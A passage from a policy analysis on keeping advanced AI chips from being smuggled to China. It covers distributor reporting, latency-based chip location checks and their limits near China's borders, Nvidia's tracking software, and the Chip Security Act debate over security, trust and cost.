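Companies have a stronger objection to the cost of these duties when their rivals don't face them. A distributor that asks for leases and ownership records may lose an honest customer to one that doesn't, so companies can find a rule for everyone easier to accept than a voluntary promise. When Congress created earlier programmes to reward informants, companies feared that employees would exaggerate or would go to the government before telling their managers. The Senate bill requires informants to swear to their information before they can receive an award, and IAPS notes that three-quarters of SEC informants in fiscal 2021 had first tried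 to report internally.

Confidentiality is harder to settle. Distributors guard their customer lists. Their reports would go to BIS, not to their suppliers, but Congress can obtain information from BIS and has just published licence records. A database locating most advanced AI servers outside the United States would also be valuable to thieves and foreign spies, and the draft has companies email their spreadsheets. BIS could use a secure portal and publish only totals by country. Those totals would be enough for researchers estimating the size of the trade, but not for a server maker checking whether a new customer already has 720 servers at a site with power for 350.

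## Could chips prove where they are?

A sales database depends on companies filing accurate reports, and a cloud company that smuggles servers into China won't report it. Location verification would get some of the same information from the chips themselves. Grunewald and Fist (CNAS, 2025) recommend that chip designers add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China, partly for the data this would produce.

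Smugglers can fake GPS signals, so IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a message. This method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and officials mostly need to know which country a chip is in.

### How the check works

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
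2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature could only have come from that chip.

Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because it depends on the random number. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the message has to go there and back, so a round trip of t ms gives:

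maximum distance = 200 × t / 2 = 100t km

If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 5 ms, it is within 500 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so an answer from there would take almost 20 ms even over a perfectly straight cable. From Shenzhen it would take about 26 ms.

In practice, a chip's answer takes longer than the formula's minimum. Kuala Lumpur is about 310 km from Singapore, but suppose the cable between them is 450 km long and that signing and network equipment add 2 ms. The answer then takes 6.5 ms, which shows only that the chip is within 650 km of the landmark, but that is enough to rule out China.

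Delays of this kind can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A chip that is where it should be may look as if it could be in China when its network is congested, though the landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest answer. A smuggler in Shenzhen can delay an answer but can't get it to Singapore faster than light. The check can therefore prove that a chip is not in China, but a slow answer doesn't prove that it is.

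The figure of 200 km per ms applies to ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per ms, so a cautious distance limit would be 150t instead of 100t. The 5 ms response would then put the chip within 750 km, which makes no difference in Singapore.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that unusually fast private lines could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This is mainly a problem for systems that estimate location from typical internet delays, such as the method described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which uses each landmark's past measurements to pick the likeliest place. It does not affect systems that assume only that signals cannot travel faster than light.

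The guarantee also depends on the landmark being trustworthy and the key staying in the chip. Someone who copied the key could answer from a different machine near the landmark.

### Chips close to the Chinese border

The method gets harder to use as the distance to China shrinks. This table shows roughly how much extra delay an honest answer can have, at 200 km per ms, before the landmark can no longer rule out mainland China:

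| Chip's location | Distance to the nearest part of mainland China | Extra delay allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | Nearly 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Tokyo | 1,100 km | 11 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8 ms |
| Taipei | 170 km | 1.7 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 ms |

With the 2 ms of extra delay from the Kuala Lumpur example, chips that really are in the first three places would pass easily, but those in Taipei and Hanoi would fail. Moving the landmark doesn't help. A landmark 500 km south of Hanoi is farther from China, but it is also farther from the chip, so the margin is still at most 1.4 ms.

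Avellar and Grunewald suggest dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries. More landmarks can't raise the limits in the table, but a chip's answer is more likely to stay within them if a landmark is close, because it passes through less cable and fewer routers. An inspection might be simpler for a data centre in Hanoi.

The check is easier in most of the countries in the known smuggling cases, though Taiwan is the main exception. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are far enough from China for it to work with ordinary network delays.

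### What the answers would add to the record

In the invented example of the 320 servers sold to a cloud company in Johor, the database still listed all of them there after 200 had gone to Shenzhen. If all 2,560 chips had to respond to a landmark every day, the 1,600 in those 200 servers would stop responding. BIS would know their last recorded owner, their last confirmed location and the day they stopped.

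A few chips would stop responding even without smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing centre, which found that operators physically replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, the Johor company would lose 11 or 12 chips a year, so the loss of 1,600 in a month would be obvious. The removal of one chip a month would be hard to notice, but smuggling 1,600 that way would take more than a century.

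Across the whole trade, if 2 to 2.5 million chips go abroad in a year, ordinary replacements would account for roughly 9,000 to 11,000 of them, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025. Network faults, bankruptcies and idle data centres would also make chips go silent for innocent reasons, and the supercomputing study didn't count those cases. Even so, monthly totals by country and type of buyer would probably show whether diversion was rising or falling.

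The check would also have made the dummy servers in the Supermicro case much less useful, because a replica has no working chip and can't sign anything. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers as a first screen and then have a powered-on chip prove its identity.

But the check only works once someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network. A server in a crate can't respond, so servers that disappear from a warehouse would look the same as servers waiting for a data centre to open. A deadline for the first response would help. In the Supermicro case, the servers that prosecutors specifically say reached China left in April and May 2025. If every chip had been required to respond within 60 days of delivery, the chips in those servers would have been overdue by mid-July at the latest, before the auditors visited in August.

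### What would stay hidden

Anyone who smuggled a server into Shenzhen would keep its chips from responding to the landmark servers that check their location. BIS would then know that the chips had left Johor, but not whether they had gone to China, to Russia or into storage. The name on record would be that of the last declared owner, which could be a front company.

Chips sold without the feature are a bigger problem. Most of the chips smuggled through 2025 will never get it, because their owners in China have no reason to install an update. Honest owners outside China could add the feature to some older chips, but smugglers would then prefer to buy chips without it.

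Some legitimate sites keep their chips off the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, says audits can cover these sites. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline would leave little time to bring a chip back from China, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement. They expect these spot checks to be highly effective.

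Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, are more doubtful about mail-in checks. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, said they had reviewed five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspections and delay checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Mail-in and video inspections were not secure enough.

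A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its response to the landmark would be the same in both cases. This objection has mattered more since November 2026, because renting out enough chips to Chinese companies now requires a licence.

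### Tests so far

Public tests of the method are modest. Avellar and Grunewald report that someone has built a rudimentary version for the H100, which shows that the basic exchange can work on a chip already in wide use. Running it on a million chips, some of whose owners want to cheat, would be much harder.

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) addresses the risk that someone with physical access could extract a chip's key. Its method identifies each chip by small differences in its hardware rather than by its key, and matched chips correctly up to 100 per cent of the time in small-scale tests. *5G CATS* (2026) calls delay checks the state of the art but notes that they only produce a report, which someone else must act on. It proposes a system that uses 5G mobile networks and can act directly against a chip outside its permitted area.

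The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. The result evidently doesn't depend on a single assumption, though it is only as reliable as the ranges the researchers chose. Feldgoise said delay checks have serious limitations, and the researchers recommend physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on leads.

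### Nvidia's software

Nvidia already has software that estimates where chips are. The company describes it as an optional tool for data centre operators to monitor the health of their chips. According to TechSpot, the customer installs a program that collects data and sends it to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud platform, and the dashboard also shows the chips' physical location.

The Decoder reports that Nvidia's feature locates a chip using delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, not GPS, and is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. That sounds more like a best guess than a hard limit, based on the speed of light, on how far the chip could be from a server. According to TechInformed, Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger security functions than earlier generations, and was exploring options for older chips.

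This software would have done little against smuggling as an optional tool, since a front company could choose not to install it. Nvidia's new requirement that specialist cloud companies abroad use Fleet Intelligence therefore matters more than the technology, because a customer that refuses can now lose its supply of chips. But the requirement is Nvidia's own, so Nvidia decides whom to exempt and what to do when chips stop sending data.

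### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Senate bill would require chips and servers under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

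The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the commerce secretary would have to require a mechanism that allows, as far as practicable, "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and "periodic on-site audits" would qualify.

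The secretary could therefore carry out the law without requiring any chip to respond to a landmark. Daily responses would show officials when chips disappear, while an annual audit would show only that the chips were there, or seemed to be, on the day of the visit. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, seems right to say that "periodic" doesn't mean random or unannounced, and that a company that knows the date can prepare. Rehman also notes that the May 2025 version had shorter deadlines.

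Supporters of the bill then attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott's backing on 3 December 2026 was the last approval they needed. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes lawmakers' support partly to fresh criticism of Huang from both parties.

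The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill includes new requirements for companies to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. McGuire told them that the negotiators had softened another chip bill, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. The tracking provisions may also have changed since March.

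If the bill passes with a one-year deadline like the one in the March text, the requirement would take effect around the end of 2027. By then, sellers would have exported another year's worth of chips without it.

### Security, trust and cost

Critics of the Chip Security Act worry most about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could compromise the systems that run on the chips, including those of US allies. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that attaching the proposal to the defence bill is inhibiting debate.

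The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. But the passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be construed as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which is not a ban. The passage also doesn't address ordinary bugs, which any added software can have.

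The security risk depends on how much software the location check needs. A program that only signs random numbers gives an attacker little to exploit, but adding reports on temperature, power use and inventory increases the risk. The fear that tracking could lead to remote control also has some basis, since *5G CATS* proposes a system that can act against chips as well as locate them.

In July 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20 (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The regulator said US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Its statement, as Schneier quotes it, gives no technical evidence, and Nvidia says its chips have no back doors, kill switches or spyware. In July 2026 Beijing called the three chip bills a threat to global supply chains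 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

China's complaints are not much of a reason to drop location checks, whose purpose is to keep chips from reaching China without permission. The views of buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf matter more, because those buyers could go elsewhere if they don't trust American chips. The Action Fund argues that checks would help with these customers, because BIS could allow more exports if it knew where the chips were. A Malaysian company might well prefer sending a daily signal to applying for a licence, as it must now. But BIS would have to let the signal replace the application, because requiring both would only add to the company's paperwork.

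Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Spread over 2 to 2.5 million exported chips, the running cost is between $1 and about $6 per chip, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The estimates exclude the cost of investigating why chips stopped responding if, for example, 1,600 of them did so in Johor.
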